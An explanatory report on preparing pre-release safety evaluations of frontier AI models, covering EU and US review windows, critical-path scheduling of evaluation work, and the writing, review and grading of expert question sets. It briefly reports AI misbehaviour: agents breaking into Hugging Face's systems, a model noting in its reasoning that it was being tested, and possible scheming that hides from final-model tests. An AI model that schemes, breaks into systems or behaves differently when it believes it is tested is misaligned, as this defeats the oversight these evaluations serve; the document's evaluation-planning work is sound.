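# Preparing AI model evaluations before the model is available

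## Testing before release and the time allowed for it

Pre-release evaluation tests a new AI model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. It applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given time, because these may be able to break into computer systems, help an untrained person make a weapon, or work for hours on a computer without supervision. An evaluation is one or more tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards restrain it. The review window, the time between evaluators' first access to the model and the decision on its release, often lasts only days or a few weeks.

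### Who tests, and what the results decide

The developer does most of the testing, since it has the model first and can test unfinished versions during training. Outside evaluators then check part of that work. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how long a task AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) can finish on their own. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them.

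Governments also test models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute, created in 2023, routinely tests advanced models before release with the voluntary participation of developers, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce. The center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release, but these did not cover other frontier companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

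The American center is in a weak position to do slow preparatory work. Its funding is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to an Associated Press report published in Spanish by El Comercio as *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. It has lost staff, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its findings. Its new name, CAISSI, replaces "AI" with "superintelligence".

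The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the clearest description of how these tests inform the decision to release a model. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission published the chapter in July 2025, and it covers only the most advanced models. Developers who sign it define risk tiers in advance, in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They release the model only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests missed part of the model's ability. Otherwise they hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards, and assess it again.

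An evaluation therefore has to show whether the model falls above or below a tier's threshold. Even a careful score is of little use for the decision if it doesn't show this.

American rules contain no equivalent decision. Developers choose whether to release a model, although the federal government has sometimes intervened by other means. The Congressional Research Service mentions one case in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

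### The main kinds of test

Question sets contain expert-level questions, on virology for example, and testers score the model's answers. For agent tasks, testers place the model in an agent environment, a closed-off computer setting with tools, and score the outcome, such as whether it broke into a mock network. Uplift trials compare people working with the model to people working without it to measure how much it helps. In attacks on safeguards, often called red-teaming, testers try to trick or pressure the model into doing what its developer trained it to refuse.

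All four appear among the Code's examples of evaluation methods. The Code also requires open-ended testing, which is probably the hardest part to prepare in advance because evaluators explore the model for behaviour that nobody thought to write a test for.

Any of these tests can make a model look weaker than it is, for example because of a clumsy prompt or a missing tool. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, further training or a better scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act). Under the Code, evaluators must at least match the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model, and must also match the tools and scaffolds that the developer plans for its products. Meeting both requirements takes time with the model itself.

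### Europe: at least 20 business days, as an example

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires developers to give evaluation teams enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most risks and methods.

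This is an example of how much time is usually enough, not a fixed minimum. A developer that allowed 12 days would not have broken a numerical rule, but it would need to explain its choice.

The figure also covers all four activities, including design. A team that spent three weeks writing a test from scratch would have one week left to fix it, run it and read the results. So 20 days is believable for a team adapting an existing test, but much less so for one writing a new test. The drafters' mention of novelty supports this.

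Appendix 3.5 entitles outside evaluators to the same amount of time, adequate computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The glossary of the PDF edition, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines an evaluator as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer.

Developers can do without outside evaluators only if the model is no riskier than an earlier model that qualifies as a safe reference, or if they searched early and found no one qualified. The drafters' example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days, which is as long as the suggested testing period. A developer that starts looking when the model is ready could search for four weeks before anyone runs a test.

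Several other provisions move work earlier. Developers gather what the Code calls model-independent information, through literature reviews, expert interviews and forecasts, and use it to design their evaluations. They run lighter tests at set points during training. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. That estimate would be very useful to outside evaluators because it gives a rough date by which harder tests need to exist. The Code requires developers to share it with the EU's AI Office, but outside evaluators may never see it.

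### The United States: up to 30 days

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", a label that depends on the model's cyber capabilities. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order rules out using this section to create a licensing or preclearance requirement.

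The American and European periods are almost the same length, since 30 calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays. But the European figure describes a minimum of 20 business days, while the American framework envisages a maximum of 30 days, so a developer that gave the government five days would still be within the terms of the order.

The testing period under the American order also ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. Testing could continue between the two releases, but the order does not provide for it.

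The executive order seeks 30 days of government access to frontier models, down from 90 in a May draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An evaluator with 90 days could build at least some tests after seeing the model, but with 30 days most tests have to exist already. The Congressional Research Service writes that possible gaps in the scheme include a review too short to identify the risks, developers declining to take part, and criteria that cover too few models.

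The order also gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to prepare by developing a classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities and setting the threshold at which a model becomes "covered". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. The 60 days are twice as long as the government would have to examine any one model, but that is still not long for building a new benchmark.

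Little is known about the resulting framework. An official confirmed in early August that it was final and that industry representatives would meet the next day to discuss it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capability. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, so it is unclear whether it keeps the 30-day figure.

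Evaluators outside government cannot design tests around a secret threshold or check whether their results agree with the classified ones. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside positioned to catch errors. She proposes using federally funded research centers as independent assessors, but concedes that this would take extra time. That time would be hard to fit in if the window stays at 30 days.

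The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November 2026, would make NSA review mandatory and extend it to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* gives the review period as 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an agency that spent the review period building its tests would lose its say over the release.

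Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the milestones reported from that meeting covers how long outsiders get to test a new model.

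### Access can change at short notice

Even a well-prepared evaluator may not get the model when it expects to. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

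By then, the institute had already missed one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not provide and said was available only to a set of US organizations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month. According to Mint, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

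On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had already reversed the request, so American developers could again give the institute early access without going against the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The episode matters for scheduling because reviews take longer one after another than side by side. If US agencies had used their full 30 days before the British institute could start, and the developer had kept to its release date, the institute's testing time would have shrunk by up to 30 days, possibly to nothing. Nobody outside the negotiations could have predicted the episode in August, or known in September that it would be over by mid-October.

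An evaluator has little control over when it gets access to a model or how long that access lasts, but it can decide how much of its own work is ready when access begins. If building a test takes months and access lasts about four weeks, the evaluator must work out which parts to finish before the model arrives.

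## Sorting the work by what it needs from the model

An evaluator can sort the tasks in an assessment by the minimum each one needs from the model. Some need no model, and others can be done with any existing model. A few need an early checkpoint, a version of the new model that the developer saved partway through training. The rest need the final model, sometimes with its safeguards in place, and only these have to wait for the review window.

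Tasks can be sorted by the least capable model that would be good enough for each. For example, engineers debugging an agent environment can use an old model to find most of the faults, because it also gets stuck when a tool is broken. They would prefer the new model, since that is the one they will test there, but using an old one lets them start months earlier.

The work has to be split into small tasks before it can be sorted. A task as large as "test the model's hacking ability" needs the final model, although most of the labour in it doesn't. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a test that can be split this way. Researchers take the openings of real conversations with earlier models, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply in each. Then they audit the replies for misbehaviour. They can collect the openings and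 remove identifying details before the new model is available, so only the replies and the audit have to wait.

### Where each task falls

Most of the slow work needs either no model or an old one.

| Part of the assessment | Least model that would do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios and literature review | None | Experts and published work supply the material |
| Expert questions and answer keys | None | Experts write and check them |
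| Agent environments: tasks, tools and scoring code | None | This is ordinary software engineering |
| Human baselines | None | People do the tasks |
| Protocol and decision rules | None | Evaluators should fix them before seeing results |
| Access terms, security checks and recruitment | None | These involve people and contracts |
| Debugging of environments and scoring | Any existing model | Any capable agent runs into broken tools |
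| Automated graders | Any existing model | Experts can check the grader's marks on old answers |
| General scaffold | Any existing model | Tools, memory and loop differ little between models |
| Conversation openings from real use | Any existing model | They come from earlier models' users |
| Rehearsal of the whole assessment | Any existing model | Staff practise the same steps |
| First check of difficulty for the new model | Early checkpoint | It gives a rough idea of the final score |
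| Prompts and scaffold settings for the new model | Early checkpoint | It probably shares many of the final model's habits |
| Tests for scheming during training | Early checkpoint | The final model may no longer show the signs |
| Final elicitation | Final model | Later training can change what works |
| Scored runs, transcript review and reruns | Final model | The decision is about this model |
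| Open-ended exploration | Final model | Nobody knows beforehand what to look for |
| Attacks on safeguards | Final model with safeguards | The model and its safeguards work together |
| Uplift trial sessions | Final model | Participants work with it |
| Report and decision | Final model | Both depend on its results |

"The final model" covers several versions, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists those a developer can provide. A helpful-only version lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Developers can also switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and replies, or let evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data.

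Capability tests need the finished model but not its safeguards, so they can start while the developer is still working on its classifiers. Tests that attack the safeguards need the classifiers in the form users will encounter. It makes sense to agree in advance which version each test needs, because a missing version can delay a test that is otherwise ready.

### Tasks that are only partly separable

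Experts can write hard questions before a model exists, but they can't know how hard the questions will be for it. When FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, appeared in late 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of it. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the problems would resist AI for at least several years. A couple of months later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, as Grey and Segerie recount in *Safety by Measurement* (2025).

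If an existing model already solves a task, a more capable one almost certainly will too, so the task is too easy to rule anything out. But if every existing model fails, that is only weak evidence that the new one will. Evaluators can guard against this by building tasks over a wide range of difficulty, including some that look much too hard. If the developer offers a checkpoint, they can then see roughly where in that range the new model falls.

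Some scaffold tuning also has to wait for the new model. Engineers can write the tools, memory and loop with any model, but a new model may call tools differently or do better with fewer instructions. Charnock and colleagues note that scaffolding can change performance significantly even when the model stays the same, so a scaffold that suits last year's model could make the new one look weaker than it is.

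Evaluators can start some of their attacks on safeguards before the final model is available. The deepest level of access that Charnock and colleagues describe lets evaluators test the classifiers separately from the model. If the developer finishes the classifiers first and shares them, evaluators can look for gaps before the model arrives. They still have to attack the whole system later, because the model may refuse a prompt that gets past a classifier. Developers may be reluctant to share the classifiers, since a leak would help real attackers.

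Checkpoints have a different weakness, because behaviour changes during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding about how often o3 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. The rate rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training, so an evaluator who relied on the early measurement would have underestimated the later rate by a factor of ten.

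Tests for scheming, though, may work better on a checkpoint than on the final model. A scheming model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that the signs may appear partway through training and then disappear from view, so that tests of the final model miss them. Apollo says that it is very uncertain about this, and that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments.

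Apollo's argument about delay is stronger. Tests of the final model "sit on the critical path", since every day of testing delays the release, whereas tests of checkpoints can run alongside training. The evaluator can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or test the checkpoints itself through a remote connection. Apollo prefers the remote connection because it lets evaluators follow up on anything odd.

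Apollo plans to offer these assessments, so it has an interest in presenting them as cheap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes the same point about delay but cites Apollo for it, so it isn't independent support. The scheduling logic is still sound if the developer can spare staff and computing power during training.

### Finding the critical path

The term "critical path" comes from project scheduling. Engineers and mathematicians at the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand began developing the critical path method in December 1956 to schedule construction work, as Kelley, Walker and Sayer recall in *The origins of CPM* (1989).

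A planner lists the tasks, estimates how long each one takes, and notes which tasks have to finish before others can start. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, suggest asking what comes immediately before each task, what comes immediately after it, and what can happen at the same time. They treat deliveries as tasks too, so the arrival of the model belongs in the plan.

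The planner then works forward from the start. A task can begin once everything it depends on has finished, which gives its earliest start. Working backward from the end gives its latest start, the last moment at which it can begin without delaying the whole project. The difference is the task's float:

float = latest start − earliest start

A task with no float is critical, and a day's delay in it delays the project by a day. Critical tasks form at least one unbroken chain from start to finish. Any such chain is a critical path, and its length is the shortest time the project can take.

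The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand for a small project. Kelley later estimated that drawing the network of tasks and working out these dates provides 90% of the method's value.

*Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, warns that very large float may mean the plan is missing a link between tasks. For example, an evaluation plan might give the protocol months of float because writing it takes only a few weeks. But if the protocol defines what counts as success, the engineers who write the scoring code need at least that part early.

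Evaluators may be able to plan many tests of a model before seeing what it does, as planners at DuPont's Louisville plant did with maintenance shutdowns. Staff there had doubted this was possible because they never knew exactly what a reactor needed until they opened it. But Kelley and Walker say that most jobs came up at every shutdown, and that most of the others were at least 90% likely. The planners prepared a small library of typical schedules, usually fewer than 12, and fitted unexpected work into the slack in jobs that weren't critical.

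The average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, according to the method's inventors, who by then worked for a company that sold it. A new AI model can also differ from its predecessor much more than a reactor changes between shutdowns. But evaluators repeat many steps for every model, and they can plan those steps while leaving some spare time for surprises.

### An illustrative schedule

In an example assessment with invented durations, building the agent environments takes 24 weeks, or 120 working days. Meanwhile, experts write the questions and evaluators write the protocol. Both finish sooner, so neither adds to the total time.

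The work with the model takes another 20 working days: 5 for set-up and elicitation, 4 for scored runs, 5 for transcript review and reruns, 3 for reporting and 3 for the decision. A team that finishes the 120 working days of advance work before it gets the model therefore needs 20 working days from that point instead of 140, a cut of 86%.

A separate group spends 10 days attacking the safeguards. It can start as soon as access begins and has to finish before reporting starts.

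| Task with the model | Length in working days | Earliest start, in days after access | Latest start, in days after access | Float in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up and elicitation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scored runs | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Transcript review and reruns | 5 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Attacks on safeguards | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Reporting | 3 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Decision | 3 | 17 | 17 | 0 |

Because the attacks have 4 days of float, the developer can supply the final classifiers 3 days late without delaying the decision. If it supplies them 6 days late, the decision slips by 2 days.

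The table also shows where extra staff would help. Another transcript reviewer might shorten the window, but another person attacking the safeguards wouldn't. Kelley and Walker found the same pattern in their analysis of the construction of a DuPont chemical plant, where only about 10% of the jobs were critical. They calculated that speeding up just those jobs would save two months and add about 1% to direct costs.

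Real windows have often been much shorter than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues report in their paper on external access that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models Anthropic released in 2025. In five working days, the team in the example would finish its set-up but have no scores.

### Where advance work stops saving time

Once the environments, questions and protocol are ready, building more of them doesn't shorten the window. If the team spent 48 weeks on environments instead of 24, its tests might be better, but it would still need 20 working days with the model. It might need longer, since more tests mean more runs and more transcripts to read.

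To get below 20 days, the team has to shorten the work it does with the model. Suppose it rehearses on a proxy model, an older or unfinished model that stands in for the new one. If this cut set-up from 5 days to 2, the window would fall to 17 days.

The attacks on safeguards now have only 1 day of float, so cutting the scored runs from 4 days to 2 would shorten the window by only 1 more day, to 16. Set-up, runs and review would then take 9 days together, but the attacks would still take 10, and reporting would have to wait for them.

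An uplift trial changes the schedule far more, because its participants need the model for the whole trial. If the trial takes 40 working days, reporting and the decision afterwards extend the window to 46 working days, more than twice the 20 to 22 weekdays in the American order's 30-day maximum. Rehearsing the other tests no longer shortens the window, since they all finish weeks before the trial does.

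In general, the window cannot be shorter than the longest chain of tasks that need the model. If *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₖ are the lengths of tasks that each have to wait for the one before, and all of them need the model or its results, then the window *W* satisfies

*W* ≥ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ

This holds for every such chain, so the longest one sets the minimum time. Reporting and the decision belong in the chain because they need the results. An evaluator can lower the minimum by doing part of a critical task with a weaker model, doing the task faster, or running it alongside others. Dropping the task also lowers the minimum, but leaves less evidence for the decision.

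The actual window will often be longer than this minimum. Kelley and Walker point out that the method assumes there are enough people and equipment for every task. If the team in the example had no separate group to attack the safeguards and started that work only after finishing the transcript review, the original 20 days would become 30.

It is also hard to estimate how long transcript review will take. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They planned two days at OpenAI's offices and needed six, according to Charnock and colleagues in their paper on embedded assessments. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and spent about $400,000 on AI to help. A planned test should produce more orderly records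 than an incident does, but agents that work for hours will still leave a lot to read.

Planning with average durations makes the schedule look too short, which is one of Kelley and Walker's criticisms of PERT, a similar method that the US Navy developed. In the 17-day version of the example, suppose that set-up, runs and review together are equally likely to take 8 or 14 days, and that the attacks on safeguards are independently equally likely to take 7 or 13. The averages are 11 and 10 days, so reporting seems likely to start after 11 days. But reporting has to wait until both are finished, which takes 12.25 days on average. GAO recommends simulating the schedule with uncertainties like these and adding enough reserve time to reach a chosen level of confidence.

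Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that the model could change significantly during a window of 20 business days, leaving evaluators to test something too different from the released version. If a new version arrived after 12 days of the 20-day schedule, and the team repeated the runs, the review and the attacks on safeguards, the decision would move from day 20 to day 28. The evaluator and the developer can at least agree before access begins which changes would require new runs.

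## Writing and checking expert questions

An evaluator can finish a question set months before the review window opens. The set consists of questions and an answer key. If the answers are open-ended, it also needs a rubric that defines what earns credit.

Most of the difficulty is in checking the questions. Experts reviewed both Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, two of the best-known question sets, but each still had errors in a large share of its questions when it was released.

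### From a threat to a list of questions

The evaluator starts with a threat, such as an untrained person trying to grow a dangerous virus, and lists the steps that person would have to complete. For each step, specialists work out what a beginner wouldn't know, and the questions test that knowledge. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes biosecurity tests for AI agents, recommends matching each task to a single step so that evaluators can estimate a model's ability to complete the whole sequence.

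It helps to report a score for each step. A model that scores 90% on five steps and 10% on the sixth averages 77%, but someone relying on it would probably still get stuck at the sixth.

SecureBio, a group that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test around failed laboratory work, as it explains in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Virologists mostly learn this kind of troubleshooting from colleagues, so it is where a beginner without experienced help is most likely to fail.

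Question writing can start before the threat analysis is complete. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that staff at the British institute developed the two together and used early results to decide which threats to analyse further. They also advise question writers to keep in mind who would be asking. For example, a beginner's question might contain a common misconception. They often saw writers produce exam questions instead of the questions a real user would ask.

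The evaluator also has to choose between a broad set of questions and a narrow one. Humanity's Last Exam is broad, with 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Many developers report scores on broad sets, which makes models easy to compare, but a high score doesn't show which danger has grown. In a call for proposals that closed in 2025, Open Philanthropy preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of general skills that might lead to them. Narrow sets require scarcer specialists, and each threat needs a separate set. A narrow set is still usually the better choice when a release decision depends on a defined risk tier.

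### Recruiting authors and choosing a format

SecureBio required its question writers to have at least a year of graduate-level research experience in virology, and they averaged almost six years. It recruited many of them by email, but talking to virologists at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting worked especially well. An evaluator who wants to recruit at a conference has to plan around its date. By SecureBio's count, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions, while AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of experts as 57.

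The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI recruited far more widely for Humanity's Last Exam. They offered $500,000 in prizes and drew nearly 1,000 contributors (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The prize money comes to $200 for each of the 2,500 questions they kept, not counting staff costs.

Open Philanthropy expected its grants for evaluation work to be between $0.2 million and $5 million and to last six months to two years. Those grants were mainly for agent tests and research, so a question set alone should usually cost less. Even six months is much longer than any review window being discussed in Europe or the United States.

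Question writers need to know the answer format before they start. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers instantly, but a model that guesses among four options gets 25% right on average, and it can also reach the right answer by ruling out the others. Open answers are much harder to mark, but Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer them, typically at 100 to 400 words, because they are closer to how people use a chatbot.

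FrontierMath avoids both problems by asking for an exact result. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and a computer checks the answer. This works only when a question has one exact answer, which questions about laboratory troubleshooting rarely have. SecureBio wrote its questions so that evaluators can use them in either format.

### Review by other experts

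In a thorough review, a second expert answers the question without seeing the answer key, and the author and reviewer then settle any difference. SecureBio used double-blind review, in which the author and reviewer don't know who the other is, and reviewers also edited the questions. At the British institute, people or models answer the questions, and staff then revise the questions and marking guidance together. They usually do this two or three times.

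SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts with web access and dropped the ones they could answer. Attackers already have search engines, so a question they can answer by searching doesn't measure what the model adds. Phan and colleagues also filtered out searchable questions.

After all this, SecureBio had lost more than a third of its questions and had 322 left. At that rate, a team that needs 200 questions would need to commission at least 310.

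SecureBio then gave virologists questions from their own specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole set. Models have improved since, and a SecureBio speaker in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes many biology tests as nearly saturated, meaning scores are too high to tell models apart.

The experts' score is harder to interpret. SecureBio says the score is low because each answer reflects the consensus of a few virologists, which individual virologists often miss. Ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key would also lower the score, and SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the key. By comparison, experts with PhDs scored 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, according to Open Philanthropy. When experts do badly, the evaluator can show them the key and ask whether they accept it.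 If they accept the answer to a question, the question was probably just hard.

Checking answers properly takes a lot of labour. If two people review each of 300 questions, the work takes 50 hours at five minutes per review and 600 hours at an hour per review. Split among ten reviewers, 600 hours is about eight working days each.

### How errors survive review

Humanity's Last Exam put its questions through two rounds of review, but reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. This was a weak check on questions meant to be at the limit of expert knowledge.

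An earlier screening step had probably made errors more common. The organisers wanted questions that the best models of the time would get wrong, so they tested each question on models first. About 70,000 attempts produced roughly 13,000 questions that went on to human reviewers. A question with an incorrect answer key passes this screening easily, because even a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

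If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and all of these passed the filter, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%. The real numbers are unknown, and some attempts may have been repeats, but a filter like this can turn a small error rate into a large one. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) also traces the errors to this selection rule.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit lab that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, used its own agent and outside experts to audit 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. According to Ríos, published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted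 set of questions.

The organisers' own checks gave lower figures. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, and with 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. Scale AI also announced a bounty for people who found serious errors.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, later checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. The repaired group includes questions where only the worked solution was wrong, which doesn't affect a model's score. Most of the faulty answers they found were incorrect, and fewer were incomplete, ambiguous or badly formatted.

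Their results also allow an estimate of how many questions had errors that affected scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 percentage points across all the text-only questions, and 38.04 points on those whose wording or answer the team had changed. If the other questions contributed nothing to the gain, the changed ones made up about 26% of the total (9.95 divided by 38.04). The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results table.

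This is close to FutureHouse's figure, although the two audits cover different questions. The size of the gain is less certain than the share, because Zhai and colleagues used models to find suspect questions and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but using models may still have favoured answers that models tend to give.

Errors can also survive when specialists both write and vet the problems, as happened with FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. A month later, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems in a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

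Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. It corrected or removed 19 of the 50 research-level problems in Tier 4 (38%), compared with 128 of the 300 problems in the easier tiers (43%). The easier tiers had been complete since February 2025, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, so some of the errors probably went uncorrected for more than a year.

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. At five hours each, solving all 350 problems independently just once would have taken 1,750 hours. A reviewer who reads the author's solution needs far less time but can easily repeat the author's mistake.

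Existing models can help reviewers choose which questions to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a study of statistics exams in which researchers flagged every multiple-choice question where at most one model's answer matched the answer key. They checked the flagged questions by hand and found that two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam had wrong keys. Some of the other flagged questions were just difficult, so a person still has to decide whether the key is wrong.

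Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' stated confidence and errors in the question or key, so it makes sense to first check questions where several models confidently give the same answer and it differs from the key. Evaluators can do all of this before the new model arrives, but it won't catch errors where the models and the question's author share a misconception.

### What a wrong key does to the score

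A wrong key lowers the highest score a model can reach. If *a* is the share of questions the model really answers correctly, *e* the share with wrong keys, and *m* how often the model happens to give the wrong answer in the key, then

score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *m* × *e*

For open answers, *m* is usually close to zero because there are many ways to be wrong. The table uses *m* = 0 and assumes the wrong keys are spread evenly over easy and hard questions.

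| True accuracy | Score if 10% of keys are wrong | Score if 20% are wrong | Score if 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| 80% | 72% | 64% | 56% |
| 90% | 81% | 72% | 63% |
| 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% |

In a safety test, wrong answer keys usually make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer treats 75% as the score at which a model becomes dangerous. If 20% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly scores 72%, and the evaluator reports it as below the threshold. If 30% are wrong, even a model that answers every question correctly scores below the threshold.

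Errors in a test also make it look as if models could still improve on it. If fatal errors had made it impossible to get credit for a third of the FrontierMath problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%. An observer who saw an AI get that score might have thought the remaining problems were still too hard for AI.

Comparing the model with human experts gives some protection against errors in the answer key, because both are graded with the same key. This protection is weaker when the experts share the question author's misconception, because they then gain marks for a mistake that the model doesn't make.

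### Rubrics and automatic graders

Open answers need a rubric that describes correct, partly correct and incorrect answers. Partial credit shows when models are getting close to a correct answer, which all-or-nothing marking would hide. The rubric must also require no more than the question asks for. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that if the rubric requires two items from a list of five, the question has to ask for two.

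Experts are too slow and expensive to mark every answer, so the British institute uses a language model as the grader. Its prompt contains the question, the marking guidance and the answer. The grader reasons step by step, then chooses one of four marks: correct, partly correct, incorrect or no answer. It is told not to use outside knowledge when it marks an answer as correct. This keeps the marking consistent, but if the guidance is wrong, the grader will mark correct answers as incorrect.

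The evaluator then has experts mark a sample of the same answers and compares the two sets of marks. Percentage agreement can be misleading. If 90 of 100 answers are wrong, a grader that marks every answer as wrong agrees with the experts 90% of the time.

The institute uses Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

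The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The grader that marks every answer "incorrect" gets roughly 0. Because the marks are ordered, the statistic can also penalize confusing "correct" with "incorrect" more than confusing "correct" with "partly correct". Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen usually see values between 0.75 and 0.90 on finished question sets, so some disagreement with experts remains.

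A grader can agree well with experts overall and still favour answers from one source. To check for this, the institute compares how often the grader and the experts give full marks, looking separately at human answers and at each model's answers. It found no sign that graders favoured their own answers.

Better prompts improved the grader most. Grading each answer several times and taking the most common mark also helped, but going beyond ten repeats added little. Experts can disagree too, so it helps to have more than one mark some of the same answers. Frequent disagreement may mean the rubric needs more work.

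### Keeping the questions secret

Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and a later score may then reflect memorization. Open Philanthropy therefore recommends keeping a representative part of each set private and measuring whether models do better on the public part. Phan and colleagues kept some questions private, and Epoch AI has published only twelve FrontierMath problems.

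Secrecy also limits outside checking. FutureHouse and Alibaba could audit Humanity's Last Exam because most of it was public, whereas few outsiders could check FrontierMath for errors. An evaluator with a private question set can get some of the same benefit by hiring specialists who did not help write the questions and having them audit the set under a confidentiality agreement.

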